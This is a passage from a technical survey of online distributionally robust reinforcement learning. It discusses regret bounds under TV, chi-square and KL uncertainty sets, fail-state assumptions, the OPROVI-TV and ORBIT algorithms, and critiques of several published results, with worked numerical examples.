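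So linear regret doesn't have to mean that the learned policy is bad. In the version with ten copies, the unavoidable loss of 0.2 is less than 1% of the best robust value, about 28. The effect of the missing data depends on the probability of reaching the unseen states in the worst case and on how much the actions there can change the return. Both can be much larger than in this example. For the warehouse robot, the wrong action after a drop might damage other goods or injure someone.

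### States that training reaches too rarely

One common definition of a TV set excludes the case of an agent that can never leave the good state. Earlier papers on TV sets mostly allowed only distributions whose outcomes can also occur in the nominal environment, so the worst case couldn't send the agent from the good state to the bad one, and the choice in the bad state wouldn't matter. Lu and colleagues drop this restriction and prove that the formula reducing the TV minimum to a search over one number still holds.

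The difficulty remains even with the restriction restored. In a variant of the example, the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 2^(−H) in the nominal environment. Every state is now reachable, and under either definition the worst case can raise the probability of this move by ρ. With H = 30, the nominal probability is about one in a billion. If each episode gives the agent one chance to make the move at the step that matters, the first useful visit to the bad state takes about a billion episodes on average. At a loss of 0.02 per episode, the regret by then is about 20 million. The regret can eventually stop growing linearly, but only after more episodes than anyone could train for.

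In ordinary learning, rare states do little harm. Suppose the learner needs n visits to a state to find the right action, a wrong action there loses Δ, and training episodes reach the state with probability μ. Collecting n visits takes about n/μ episodes, and the expected ordinary loss in each is at most μΔ, so the total is at most nΔ, however rare the state is. A rarer state takes more episodes to learn, but the expected loss per episode is proportionally smaller.

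They don't cancel in robust learning. If the worst case reaches the state with probability w, each episode of the same waiting period can lose wΔ, and the total can reach nΔ·w/μ. With n = 20, Δ = 0.4 and w = 0.1, the ordinary regret from this state is at most 8 for any μ, but the robust regret can be 800 when μ is one in a thousand and 800,000 when μ is one in a million. The same ratio of worst-case to nominal visits makes learning hard under KL and chi-square sets. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) constructs hard examples for these sets.

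### A claimed bound that does not hold

*Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) claimed a much better result for TV sets, with an algorithm whose robust regret grows only like √K, assuming that nominal transitions can lead to every state. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) published a later version at a conference as *Online Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, and its abstract still claims the first regret bound for online robust learning.

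Two later groups found that the proof fails, and both consider the claimed results invalid. Lu and colleagues object that the 2022 version misuses one of its lemmas, and He and colleagues report essential flaws in two lemmas of the 2024 version. The 2022 proof applies a bound on visit counts to trajectories in the worst-case environment, although the learner counts its visits in the nominal one, which is probably the misuse Lu and colleagues have in mind.

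The variant with slip probability 2^(−H) gives a separate reason to doubt the claim. It satisfies the assumption that every state can follow every other, yet some version of it forces nearly linear regret until K is of order 2^H. When H is large enough, this regret exceeds any bound that grows like √K and polynomially in S, A and H. A valid √K bound under this assumption would therefore need another factor that becomes very large when some transitions are very rare.

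### Whether online learning is harder than offline learning

Lu and colleagues describe their result as separating online interaction from generative models and offline datasets. In a table of known results, they list online learning without further assumptions as intractable and offline learning as solvable. However, the offline entry includes a robust coverage coefficient, and they state that the dataset must have good coverage, which depends on how it was collected.

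Suppose the offline dataset for the two-state example consists of nominal episodes that start in the good state. Whatever the behaviour policy was, the dataset contains no transition from the bad state, just as the delivery robot's records never included the detour. The optimal robust policy visits the bad state with probability 0.1 in the worst case, so the coverage coefficient is infinite and the offline bounds guarantee nothing. The dataset is the same in both versions of the problem, so the offline learner, like the online one, cannot tell them apart.

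| Data available in the two-state example | Trials of an action in the bad state | Expected loss in the less favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Online episodes from the good state | 0 | at least 0.02 |
| Offline dataset of episodes from the good state | 0 | at least 0.02 |
| Offline dataset that includes the bad state at step 2 | 20 | less than 0.001 |
| Generative model | 20 | less than 0.001 |
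| Online episodes, 20 of which start in the bad state at step 2 | 20 | less than 0.001 |

In this example, the loss depends only on the number of trials in the bad state, regardless of whether the learner or someone else collected them.

More generally, suppose a behaviour policy collected a dataset by running nominal episodes from the usual starting state. An online learner that knew this policy could run it to obtain equivalent data, then apply the same offline algorithm and get the same guarantee. It could also change its policy in response to what it sees. For finding a good final policy, online access is therefore at least as powerful as such a dataset.

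The offline and online settings that Lu and colleagues compare differ in their assumptions as well as in how the learner gets data. Offline learning assumes that the dataset has good coverage, while their lower bound for online learning assumes nothing about which states the learner can reach. The early online algorithms that assumed a good exploration policy also had guarantees. Without any such assumption, learning can fail in both settings.

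Unlike an online learner, a learner with a generative model can request samples directly from the bad state. This requires no assumptions about the environment.

### How much reward-free exploration can supply

An online learner usually doesn't know which behaviour policy would give good coverage, but reward-free exploration is a way to find out. The learner first explores without trying to earn reward and builds a dataset from which it can later plan for any reward function. Steier treats this as the counterpart of offline learning, where coverage comes from the behaviour policy and the learner doesn't have to explore to get it. In the tabular setting, this exploration adds an extra factor of S to the number of episodes.

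In a simple version of such exploration, the learner takes each of the SH combinations of a state and a step in turn, sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learns a policy that collects this reward as often as possible. To collect its dataset, it then picks one of these policies at random for each episode and takes a random action when it reaches that policy's target state.

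Suppose the best policy for reaching a given state at a given step succeeds with probability μ. The learner runs that policy in one of every SH episodes and tries each action in that state equally often, so its data contain each action there in at least a fraction μ/(SAH) of episodes. A behaviour policy with the same starting state reaches the given state at that step with probability at most μ, so its dataset contains each action there in at most a fraction μ of episodes. The learner's coverage is therefore at most SAH times worse than that of any dataset collected from the same start.

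With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this factor is 200. Finding the policies takes further episodes, and a learned policy may reach its target state somewhat less often than the best policy would. The total number of episodes is still finite, and it doesn't depend on happening to choose a good behaviour policy. Exploring this way replaces much of what offline papers assume about coverage, as long as the states in question can be reached with reasonable probability.

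The usual stopping point of reward-free exploration is too early for robust learning. An ordinary explorer can ignore states that every policy reaches so rarely that they can't change any return by more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it could skip the delivery robot's detour, even though a wrong turn there lowers the robust value by 0.1. Reward-free exploration's guarantee holds for every reward function in the nominal environment, but not for other transition probabilities. A robust explorer has to search for much rarer states, and the number of extra episodes it needs depends on how much more often a policy reaches those states in the worst-case environment than in the nominal one.

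Reward-free exploration does not help in the original two-state example. Every policy reaches the bad state with probability zero, so the agent never receives the temporary reward for reaching it.

### Other starting states and the regret of exploring

Offline data can contain states that no online learner could reach, if some recorded episodes began in a different state. For example, engineers might have tested the warehouse robot with a box already on the floor. From twenty such tests, the learner could learn which action is better after a drop, even if boxes never fall in the simulator. Shi and Chi's offline setting permits such data, which is an advantage over online learning from a fixed start.

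An online learner might also be given this advantage with little effort. The simulator's owner may be able to start some episodes with a box on the floor. That is much less than a full generative model, but someone has to know which starting states to add. Under TV, good candidates are the states from which the agent can get the least reward, and the states that tend to follow them. If nobody can put the system into those states, as with many physical machines, the lower bound of Lu and colleagues applies in full.

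The other remaining difference is that an online learner incurs regret while it explores. A policy that is good at reaching a rare state may have a poor robust value. Suppose such a policy reaches the state in one episode in ten and has a robust value 0.5 below the best. Twenty visits then take about 200 episodes and add about 100 to the robust regret. An offline learner that receives records of the same 20 visits incurs none of this regret.

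This difference disappears under sample complexity, which measures the number of episodes but not how good the exploring policies were. The online learner's 200 episodes then count the same as 200 episodes in a dataset from the same behaviour policy.

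## Fail states and zero minimal value as conditions for online learning

In the two-state example, online learning fails because the worst case sends the agent to a state that training never reaches, and the choice of action there matters. If the agent could earn nothing there whatever it did, the missing data would do no harm. Two conditions build on this observation and make online learning possible for TV sets.

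### The two conditions

The stronger condition requires a set of fail states. They give zero reward under every action, and an agent that enters the set never leaves it in the nominal environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the condition with a single fail state, such as a robot that has collapsed and can't get up, to avoid computing V_min, the lowest value of any state. V_min appears in the TV formula and is hard to compute when there are too many states to list, but a fail state fixes it at zero. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) made the same assumption for online learning.

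Lu and colleagues need only a weaker condition, vanishing minimal value. It requires the best robust value at the first step to be zero in at least one state other than the one where episodes start. At every later step, some state must then also have a best robust value of zero, because the worst-case transitions must be able to move the agent from one such state to another until the episode ends.

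Their example of a task that satisfies only the weaker condition has two states, one action and two steps. State 2 gives a reward of 1, and the agent never leaves it. State 1 gives no reward, and the agent moves from it to state 2 with a nominal probability equal to the radius ρ. Neither is a fail state, since the agent can leave state 1 and state 2 gives a reward. But in the worst case the probability of leaving state 1 drops to zero, so its robust value is zero. With ρ = 0.1, for example, the nominal value of state 1 is 0.1. If the radius were 0.05 and the nominal probability still 0.1, the robust value of state 1 would be 0.05 and the weaker condition would fail.

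More generally, a state has zero robust value exactly when it gives no reward under any action and every action leads, with nominal probability at least 1−ρ, to states with zero robust value at the next step. A reward-free trap that the agent escapes 5% of the time therefore has zero robust value, like a fail state, at ρ = 0.1 but not at ρ = 0.01.

### The TV set as a set of bounded ratios

Suppose some state is worth zero. The worst case takes probability ρ from the most valuable next states and places it on that state, where it adds nothing to the average. A total probability of 1−ρ remains, and each next state s′ keeps at most its nominal probability P⁰(s′). Dividing the remainder by 1−ρ gives a distribution Q with Q(s′) ≤ P⁰(s′)/(1−ρ). Conversely, multiplying any such Q by 1−ρ and placing the missing ρ on the zero-value state gives a member of the TV set. Therefore

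min over the TV set of Σ P(s′)V(s′) = (1−ρ) · min over B of Σ Q(s′)V(s′),

where B contains every distribution whose probabilities are at most 1/(1−ρ) times the nominal ones.

For example, suppose the next states are worth 10 and 0, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and ρ = 0.1. The TV worst case lowers the first probability to 0.7, so the average is 7. In B, the second probability can rise to at most 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222, so the lowest average is about 7.78. Multiplying this by 0.9 gives 7, the same as the TV worst case.

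If the lowest value is V_min instead of zero, the right-hand side gains a term ρ·V_min. Suppose the second state is worth 4 and no state is worth less. The TV minimum is then 0.9 × 8.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.2. The set B contains only transitions possible in the nominal environment, so ρ·V_min is the only part of the update that can depend on a state the learner cannot reach. The vanishing minimal value assumption sets V_min to zero, which removes this term.

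The lowest value can be nonzero, as long as the learner knows it. If all rewards lie between 0.5 and 1, and a state that the agent can't leave always gives 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from every reward turns that state into a fail state. This lowers every policy's return by 0.5H, so the best policy stays the same.

The factor 1−ρ also solves the problem of states that training rarely reaches. With ρ = 0.2, a transition can be at most 1.25 times as likely in B as in training. After 19 transitions, a state could be 1.25¹⁹, or about 69, times as likely, but rewards at that point are weighted by 0.8¹⁹, which exactly cancels the increase. For the TV set itself, He and colleagues prove that when fail states exist, the worst case never makes a transition to a non-fail state more likely than in the nominal environment. A non-fail state that is rare in training therefore stays rare in the worst case, so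 mistakes there reduce the return only slightly on average, and no action in a fail state can be a mistake.

Lu and colleagues also apply the equivalence in reverse, to tasks whose uncertainty set is B itself and whose rewards shrink by a factor γ ≤ 1−ρ at each step. They add an artificial fail state, multiply the undiscounted rewards at step h by (γ/(1−ρ))^(h−1), and solve the resulting TV problem. The discounting keeps the multiplied rewards at or below 1, as the algorithm assumes. Without it, the largest reward at the last of 20 steps would be 69 at ρ = 0.2.

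### How OPROVI-TV works

With V_min = 0, the formula for the TV minimum becomes

max over α of { Σ P̂(s′)·min(V(s′), α) − ρα }.

*Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2024) uses the same simplification with a single fail state. We call this quantity the robust average of V.

At the start of each episode, OPROVI-TV estimates P̂ from its counts, as in the plug-in method but separately for each step. It assigns the uniform distribution to any state-action pair it has never tried.

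The learner then plans with the optimistic update described earlier, using the robust average as the minimum and capping the upper estimate Q̄ at min{H, 1/ρ}. It also keeps a lower estimate, which subtracts the bonus, as the offline algorithm DRVI-LCB does:

Q̲_h(s,a) = max{ r_h(s,a) + robust average of V̲_{h+1} − b_h(s,a), 0 }

The policy π_k takes the action with the largest Q̄, and V̄ and V̲ are the upper and lower estimates for that action. With high probability, V̄ is at least the best robust value and V̲ is at most the robust value of π_k. The learner runs π_k for one episode and updates its counts.

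The cap on Q̄ comes from a bound on how much robust values can differ between states. Over H steps, the difference is at most (1 − (1−ρ)^H)/ρ, which is never more than H or 1/ρ. Since the lowest value is zero, no state's value can exceed this bound. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the bound is 4.94, and the algorithm uses 1/ρ = 5.

OPROVI-TV sets V_min to zero even when all its upper estimates are positive. A fail state never visited in training keeps a high upper estimate, but this estimate doesn't affect the robust average for any state-action pair that has been tried. The algorithm therefore relies on a zero-value state existing but doesn't need to identify it.

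The bonus has four parts:

b_h(s,a) = √(c₁·L·Var[(V̄+V̲)/2]/N) + (2/H)·(average of V̄−V̲) + c₂·H²·S·L/N + 1/√K.

The variance and the average are over next states drawn from P̂, N is the number of times the learner has tried the pair at that step, L is a logarithmic factor, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first part is the usual sampling error. The learner doesn't know the true value function, so it computes the variance using the midpoint between its two estimates. The second part allows for error in that midpoint, and the last two cover smaller errors.

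Using the variance keeps the bonus small where outcomes are predictable. If the next state is worth 5 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is about 0.5, about a tenth of the range that a cruder bonus would use. The lower estimate is used only to make this sharper bonus possible, not to choose actions.

### Regret and the number of episodes

Because the upper and lower estimates, V̄ and V̲, enclose the true values, the regret is at most the sum over episodes of V̄ − V̲ at the initial state. In the general TV formula, the gap at one step depends on the average gap at the next state in the nominal environment, and also on ρ times the gap between the lowest upper estimate and the lowest lower estimate. This second gap can come from a state the learner never visits, and then more data doesn't shrink it. Fixing V_min at zero removes this term. The remaining gaps add up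 along the episodes the learner runs, since those take place in the nominal environment.

Along these episodes, the main part of the bonuses adds up to at most the square root of two sums multiplied together. The sum of the variances is of order min{H, 1/ρ}·HK, and the sum of 1/N is of order HSA. Up to logarithms and terms that don't grow with K, Lu and colleagues obtain

Regret(K) ≤ constant · √(min{H, 1/ρ}·H²SAK).

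The usual conversion from regret to a final policy then gives about min{H, 1/ρ}·H²SA/ε² episodes. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the horizon factor is 5 × 400 = 2,000, compared with 20³ = 8,000 for ordinary learning. For 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, robust learning needs 100 million episodes and ordinary learning needs 400 million.

Lu and colleagues state this count for every ε up to a constant times min{1, 1/(ρH)}, which is 0.25 in the example, but their proof supports a narrower range. The full regret bound has another term of order H³S²A, which is very large but doesn't grow with K. Averaged over episodes, this term falls below ε only after H³S²A/ε episodes. The main term therefore determines the count only when ε is below about min{1, 1/(ρH)}/S, or 0.0025 here. At ε = 0.1, the extra term raises the requirement from 100 million episodes to 4 billion.

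For small enough ε, the count has the same form as Shi and colleagues' rate for a generative model, with H in place of 1/(1−γ). The count is in episodes of H transitions each, while the generative-model rate is in single transitions. But transition probabilities in the finite-horizon task can change from step to step, so the learner has H times as many to estimate. At ρ = 0 the count is H³SA/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary online learning. Lu and colleagues base their claim of near-optimality on these two comparisons and don't prove a matching online lower bound for positive ρ.

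As with a generative model, the saving disappears if ε is a fixed fraction of the largest possible value.

The saving in data also starts only at ρ = 1/H, where the worst case is already severe. For H = 20, this threshold is ρ = 0.05, and even a policy that never fails in training survives to the last step in only 38% of worst-case episodes. At ρ = 0.2, it survives in 1.4%. A user who wants protection against occasional failures would choose a smaller radius and need as much data as in ordinary learning.

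### Games with several players

Robust games, in which several agents act in an environment that may change, face the same difficulty. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a regret lower bound for two players and then assume that the minimal value is zero. They consider this assumption reasonable when a game can end at any step.

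*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes fail states for each player. Its regret bound has the same form as the one for OPROVI-TV, but ρ is the smallest radius of any player and the number of joint actions replaces A. With five players and five actions each, there are 3,125 joint actions. The regret measures how much a player could gain by changing its own policy. The learner controls all the players.

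Lu and colleagues control one player against an opponent that can adapt between episodes. Their regret bound is min{H, 1/ρ}·HS·√(ABK), where B is now the number of opponent actions. The opponent's moves may differ from those the planner prepared for, so the method can't use the lower estimate and needs a cruder bonus. For the same ε and number of joint actions, this bonus multiplies the number of episodes needed by S·min{H, 1/ρ}, or 500 in the example above.

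Fail states remain the usual assumption for total variation (TV) uncertainty sets. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) assumes them, as do Ghosh and colleagues for single agents in large state spaces.

### An inventory problem

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues apply OPROVI-TV to a warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. The state is the inventory level, from −B to I, where a negative number means unfilled orders. In each period the agent orders up to Q units, then demand arrives. The agent pays a fixed cost for placing an order, a cost for each unit left in stock and a cost for each unfilled unit. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of the period's cost to the largest possible cost.

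The fail state stands for any backlog larger than B. The model doesn't describe what happens after that. It charges the maximum cost in every remaining period, so the reward is zero and no order can change it. The demand distribution may shift by a TV distance of up to ρ, and the learner needs about

min{H, 1/ρ}·H²(B+I)Q/ε²

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. The range of possible demand doesn't appear in this count. With I = 20, B = 10, Q = 10, H = 20, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 60 million episodes of 20 periods each, so the training environment has to be a simulation.

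Lu and colleagues prove that every shift in demand gives transition probabilities inside the TV set, but the set, and therefore the guarantee, also covers changes that no demand could cause. Suppose demand never exceeds 8 units. A full warehouse then has at least 12 units left after one period, yet the worst case in the TV set moves it to a backlog above 10 with probability 0.2. This can happen in every period, whatever the agent orders, so no policy has a robust value above about 4 out of 20.

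The simple policy of refilling the warehouse every period does much better against real changes in demand. Suppose an order costs 8, each unit in stock costs 1 and each unfilled unit costs 4, so the largest possible cost is 100. If the warehouse starts full and demand is never more than 8, this policy costs at most 28 per period. The reward is then at least 0.72 per period, or 14.4 in total. In this example the TV model greatly understates what the agent can guarantee, and its optimal policy guards mainly against failures that can't happen.

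If demand doesn't depend on the stock level or the order, the problem may not need exploration. The learner can pool the demand it observes in every period. Because it knows how demand changes the stock, it can then plan directly for shifts in the demand distribution.

### Adding a fail state to a task that has none

We can add a fail state to any non-robust learning problem without changing any policy's return, because no transition leads to that state. Lu and colleagues use this to show that OPROVI-TV handles every non-robust problem as the special case ρ = 0.

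With a TV set of positive radius, adding a fail state changes the problem, because the worst case can send the agent there from any state. In the three-step version of the two-state example, the best robust value was 2.79, and the wrong action in the bad state lowered it to 2.75. With a fail state added, the worst case sends the agent there instead of to the bad state, and the robust value from the start becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 under every policy. The learner has no regret in the new problem, but it still hasn't learned what to do in the bad state. If the deployment environment has no fail state, the wrong action still lowers the robust value by 0.04.

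The same calculation shows that adding a fail state lowers a policy's robust value by at most the lowest robust value of any state. The fail state removes ρ·V_min from each update, and the factor 1−ρ shrinks the effect of changes at later steps. The robust value, in the original problem, of a policy that is optimal in the new problem is therefore at most V_min below the best possible, where V_min is computed for the original problem's best policy at the first step. Apart from learning error, the same limit applies if a user runs OPROVI-TV wrongly believing that the condition holds, because the algorithm sets V_min to zero either way.

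If the lowest value is 0.1 and the initial state has value 10, the change hardly matters. But if the reward is at least 0.5 in every state at every step for 20 steps, the lowest value is at least 10 and the limit is of little use. At ρ = 0.2, no policy has a value above 4.94 in the new problem, although every policy guarantees at least 10 in the original.

In such a task it is better to add a state that the agent can't leave but that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step in training would then have a robust value of about 12.5. This is still a lower bound for the original task, and much closer to the true value.

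### Which tasks satisfy the condition

Panaganti and colleagues describe fail states as natural in most simulated and real systems. They tested their offline method on Cart-Pole and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and in both tasks a fall ends the episode. It is less clear whether other tasks have fail states.

| Task | Lowest-value state | Is the condition satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can't get up after a fall | On the ground | Yes |
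| Gambler's problem | No money left | Yes |
| Frozen Lake | In a hole | Yes |
| Robot that a person puts back on its feet | On the ground | No, it can earn reward again |
| Warehouse robot that can drop a box | Box on the floor | No, the next action still matters |
| Machine that can run at a loss or be switched off | Running at a loss | Only if it can get stuck there |
| Corridor with a reward in the twentieth room | First room | No, the agent can still reach the reward |

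A state in which nothing happens isn't always a fail state, as with the machine in the table. If running at a loss gives a reward of −1 and being switched off gives 0, rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 gives the switched-off machine about 0.5 per step. The worst case is then the running machine, where the choice of action may matter.

Lu and colleagues write that their vanishing minimal value condition naturally suits tasks with sparse rewards, but the corridor has only one reward and doesn't satisfy it. If the radius is below 1 and there are enough steps to reach the last room, even the first room has a positive robust value. Online learning can still work in the corridor because the worst case sends the agent back to the first room, which the learner can always visit, so it can estimate the lowest value from its own episodes. Vanishing minimal value is sufficient for online learning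 with a total variation uncertainty set, but it isn't necessary.

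## Visitation ratios, and whether chi-square and KL sets need an extra assumption

Assuming fail states or vanishing minimal value helps only with TV sets. The chi-square and KL formulas don't contain V_min, but their worst case can still make rare transitions common. He et al. instead limit how much more often a state is visited in the worst case than in training, an assumption that covers all three distances. Ghosh, Atia and Wang dispute that chi-square and KL sets need any such assumption.

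### The supremal visitation ratio

For a policy π, write d_h(s) for the probability of being in state s at step h in the nominal environment, and q_h(s) for the same probability in the worst-case environment of π. The supremal visitation ratio is

C_vr = max over π, h and s of q_h(s) / d_h(s).

In ordinary learning the two environments are the same, so C_vr is 1. The delivery robot's road closes in 0.1% of training episodes and 10% of worst-case episodes, so its C_vr is 100. He et al. assume that C_vr grows at most polynomially with S, A and H.

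C_vr resembles the offline coefficient C_rob, but it involves no behaviour policy, because an online learner collects its own data. It also takes the maximum over all policies, because the learner may run any of them before it finds a good one. Even a policy that nobody would deploy can therefore raise C_vr.

Under chi-square and KL sets, C_vr is always finite because the worst-case model can include only transitions that are possible in training. If each of those has a nominal probability of at least p_min, its worst-case probability is at most 1/p_min times its nominal one, so C_vr is at most (1/p_min)^(H−1). This bound can still be very large, about a million when p_min = 0.5 and H = 21.

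Under TV, C_vr is infinite if the agent can reach a state in the worst case that it never reaches in training, even if no decision matters there. Suppose a robot never falls in training but can fall in the worst case, and earns nothing after a fall. C_vr is infinite, yet OPROVI-TV can learn the task. A small C_vr is sufficient for online learning, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

### How ORBIT works

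ORBIT (Online Robust Bellman Iteration), the algorithm of He and colleagues, applies the optimistic update described earlier to all three distances. It also estimates the rewards from data and caps each value estimate at H − h + 1, the most the agent can earn from step h onward.

ORBIT keeps no lower estimate, so it can't use the variance-based bonus of OPROVI-TV. Its bonus after n visits to a state-action pair is about B/√n. Up to constants and logarithms, B is HS for TV, (1+√ρ)HS for chi-square and 1 + H√S/(ρ·p_min) for KL. The KL bonus therefore requires a value for p_min, but none of the three requires C_vr, which appears only in the guarantee.

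With the proof's constants, these bonuses are very large. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, the TV bonus falls below the largest possible return only after about 3.6 million visits to the same state-action pair at the same step. A million episodes allow at most a million such visits, so the learner would still rate every action equally at the end of the run.

The regret bound again starts from the sum of the bonuses along an episode in the policy's worst-case environment. At any one step,

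(Σ q(s)b(s))² ≤ Σ q(s)b(s)² ≤ C_vr · Σ d(s)b(s)².

The first inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The second replaces worst-case visits with training visits, at the cost of a factor C_vr. Training visits do shrink the bonuses. Each squared bonus is B²/n, and the sum of 1/n over all training visits is of order SAH, up to a logarithm. Over H steps and K episodes, the regret is therefore of order

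B·H·√(C_vr·SAK).

The regret grows with the square root of C_vr, and the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C_vr.

He et al. prove bounds of this form for uncertainty sets and for a penalised version of the problem. In the penalised version, the worst case is taken over all transition probabilities, with λ times their distance from the nominal ones added to the return. The table leaves out logarithms and a term proportional to C_vr that doesn't grow with K.

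| Distance | Regret with a set of radius ρ | Regret with a penalty of weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| TV | H²·√(C_vr·S³AK) | H²·√(C_vr·S²AK) |
| Chi-square | (1+√ρ)·H²·√(C_vr·S³AK) | (1+H/λ)·H²·√(C_vr·S³AK) |
| KL | (1+H√S/(ρ·p_min))·H·√(C_vr·SAK) | (1+λe^(H/λ)√S)·H·√(C_vr·SAK) |

These were the first online bounds for chi-square and KL sets that grow more slowly than K, but they are far from tight in the number of states and steps. With no shift and C_vr equal to 1, the TV bound requires S²H times as many episodes as the best ordinary algorithm needs, which is 200,000 times as many for 100 states and 20 steps.

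The penalised problems are often easier to solve. For TV, the planner caps next-state values at V_min + λ and takes a plain average. If the next states are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a penalty of λ = 0.5 reduces the average from 0.68 to 0.4. For KL, the planner uses the earlier formula with λ fixed and without the term λρ. The penalised KL bound doesn't depend on p_min, but it contains e^(H/λ), which is about 485 million for 20 steps and λ = 1. Raising λ to 20 reduces this factor to 2.7 but also makes the penalty for any change of environment 20 times as large, so the policy gets less protection.

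### How far the lower bound reaches

For each of the three distances, He and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(C_vr·K) on some task. A short calculation explains this rate. Suppose training reaches a state with probability μ and the worst case reaches it with probability w. Two actions there give noisy rewards whose averages differ by Δ. After K episodes the learner has about μK observations, too few to detect a difference much smaller than 1/√(μK). A difference of that size can cost wΔ in every episode, so the total is about

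wK/√(μK) = √( w · (w/μ) · K ).

If w is a constant such as one half, this is of order √(C_vr·K).

In their hardest examples, C_vr is 2^(2A) because the critical state has an exponentially small probability of being visited in training but a constant one in the worst case. The regret is at least of order 2^A·√K. With ten actions, C_vr is about a million and, ignoring constants, the average regret per episode falls below 0.1 only after 100 million episodes.

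The upper and lower bounds depend on C_vr and K in the same way, but the lower bound contains neither S nor H. It also describes the hardest task with a given C_vr, and others can be much easier. Suppose a chi-square set has radius ρ = 1 and a single transition leads to the critical state with nominal probability μ of one in a million. The worst case raises that probability to about √(ρμ), or one in a thousand, so C_vr is about 1,000. But with w = √(ρμ), the formula above gives a regret of √(ρK), which doesn't depend on μ. Under chi-square, the transition is so unlikely even in the worst case that mistakes after it add little regret.

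Raising the same probability to one half in one step would require a radius of about 250,000 for a chi-square set and about 6.2 for a KL set. The theorem as stated doesn't limit the radius, so it leaves open whether online learning is also hard for chi-square and KL sets of ordinary size.

### Experiments with ORBIT

He et al. vary C_vr directly in a task with six states, ten actions and three steps, using a total variation (TV) uncertainty set. A parameter b controls how often training visits each state, and C_vr equals 3 + 1/b, which is 13 for b = 0.1 and 103 for b = 0.01. Lowering b widened the performance gap between the learned policy and the optimal one, as the bound predicts.

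A second experiment compared ORBIT with a non-robust learner on a task with five states, five actions and three steps, in environments increasingly different from the training environment. The non-robust policy's performance fell sharply as the perturbation grew, and above a perturbation of 0.6 every robust policy outperformed it. Policies trained with uncertainty sets performed about as well as those trained with penalties.

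On Frozen Lake, ORBIT's average reward in a perturbed test environment levelled off before training ended. Across a range of perturbations, its final policies beat their non-robust counterpart in most cases. This is encouraging, but the theory guarantees only the performance of a policy drawn at random from all those the learner ran, so results for the final policies don't test the guarantee. Training took more computation with a chi-square set than with the other distances, because its one-dimensional problem has no closed-form solution.

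The last two experiments measure returns in chosen test environments, which may not be the worst in the set. Only the first experiment tests the effect of C_vr, and only for TV.

### The case against an extra assumption

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) argue in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* that missing data is a problem under TV but not under chi-square or KL, which they say handle uncertainty "more smoothly and are not affected by rarely visited states". They also object that a user can't know in advance whether C_vr is small.

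In later work on large state spaces, Ghosh and colleagues state the condition more precisely, requiring every transition in the uncertainty set to be possible in training. They warn that online learning can otherwise need exponentially many samples. Chi-square and KL sets satisfy this condition automatically. The group's 2026 paper on games, *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, repeats the point.

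Their tabular algorithm, first called RVI-f and now ORVIT, keeps upper and lower estimates and acts on the upper one, as OPROVI-TV does. Its chi-square bonus uses the variance of the next state's value. Its KL bonus has the form of DRVI-LCB's offline penalty. Up to logarithms, the claimed regret bounds are

√(H⁴(1+ρ)SAK) for chi-square,

√(H⁴e^(2H²)SAK/(p_min·ρ²)) for KL.

The revised version, retitled *ORVIT* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025), still describes the guarantees as near-optimal. In the version published at AAAI in 2026, Ghosh and colleagues state the same two bounds and say that they need no additional assumptions.

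If the chi-square bound held, it would be a large improvement, about S times smaller than ORBIT's even with C_vr = 1. The KL bound is much weaker because it contains a factor of e^(H²), which is about 8,000 for three steps and 10¹⁷³ for twenty. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to "the fundamental hardness of KL-robust control rather than proof artifacts", but their KL lower bound has no exponential factor. The KL result also makes two assumptions of its own, that no possible transition is rarer than p_min and that the number λ in the KL formula stays above some positive limit.

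Ghosh and colleagues support near-optimality with lower bounds of √(H⁴(1+ρ)SAK) for chi-square and √(H⁴SAK/((1−p_min)ρ²)) for KL. Their comparison table has p_min in place of 1−p_min in the KL bound, which makes the bound look about ten times larger when p_min is 0.01.

Both lower bounds use environments with three states. The first state leads to the second with probability p and otherwise to the third, which gives a fixed reward of 1. In the second state, the reward is noisy and depends on the action. Ghosh and colleagues set p to one half for chi-square and to 1−p_min for KL, so training reaches the second state in at least half of all episodes and C_vr is at most 2. These environments measure how hard it is to tell noisy rewards apart, so the bounds can't show whether rarely visited states make learning harder.

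The chi-square lower bound also can't hold with a universal constant for very small radii and long horizons. As ρ approaches zero, the bound approaches √(H⁴SAK), but Ghosh and colleagues quote a regret of √(H³SAK) for UCB-VI, a standard algorithm for ordinary learning.

### A chain of coin flips

A simple task tests the chi-square claim. The environment flips a fair coin n times. The first tails sends the agent to a safe state, where it stays and receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. If all n flips come up heads, the agent chooses between two actions. One always leads to a final reward of 1/2 and the other always leads to 0. The task has two versions, which differ only in which action leads to 1/2. It needs four states, two actions and n + 2 steps.

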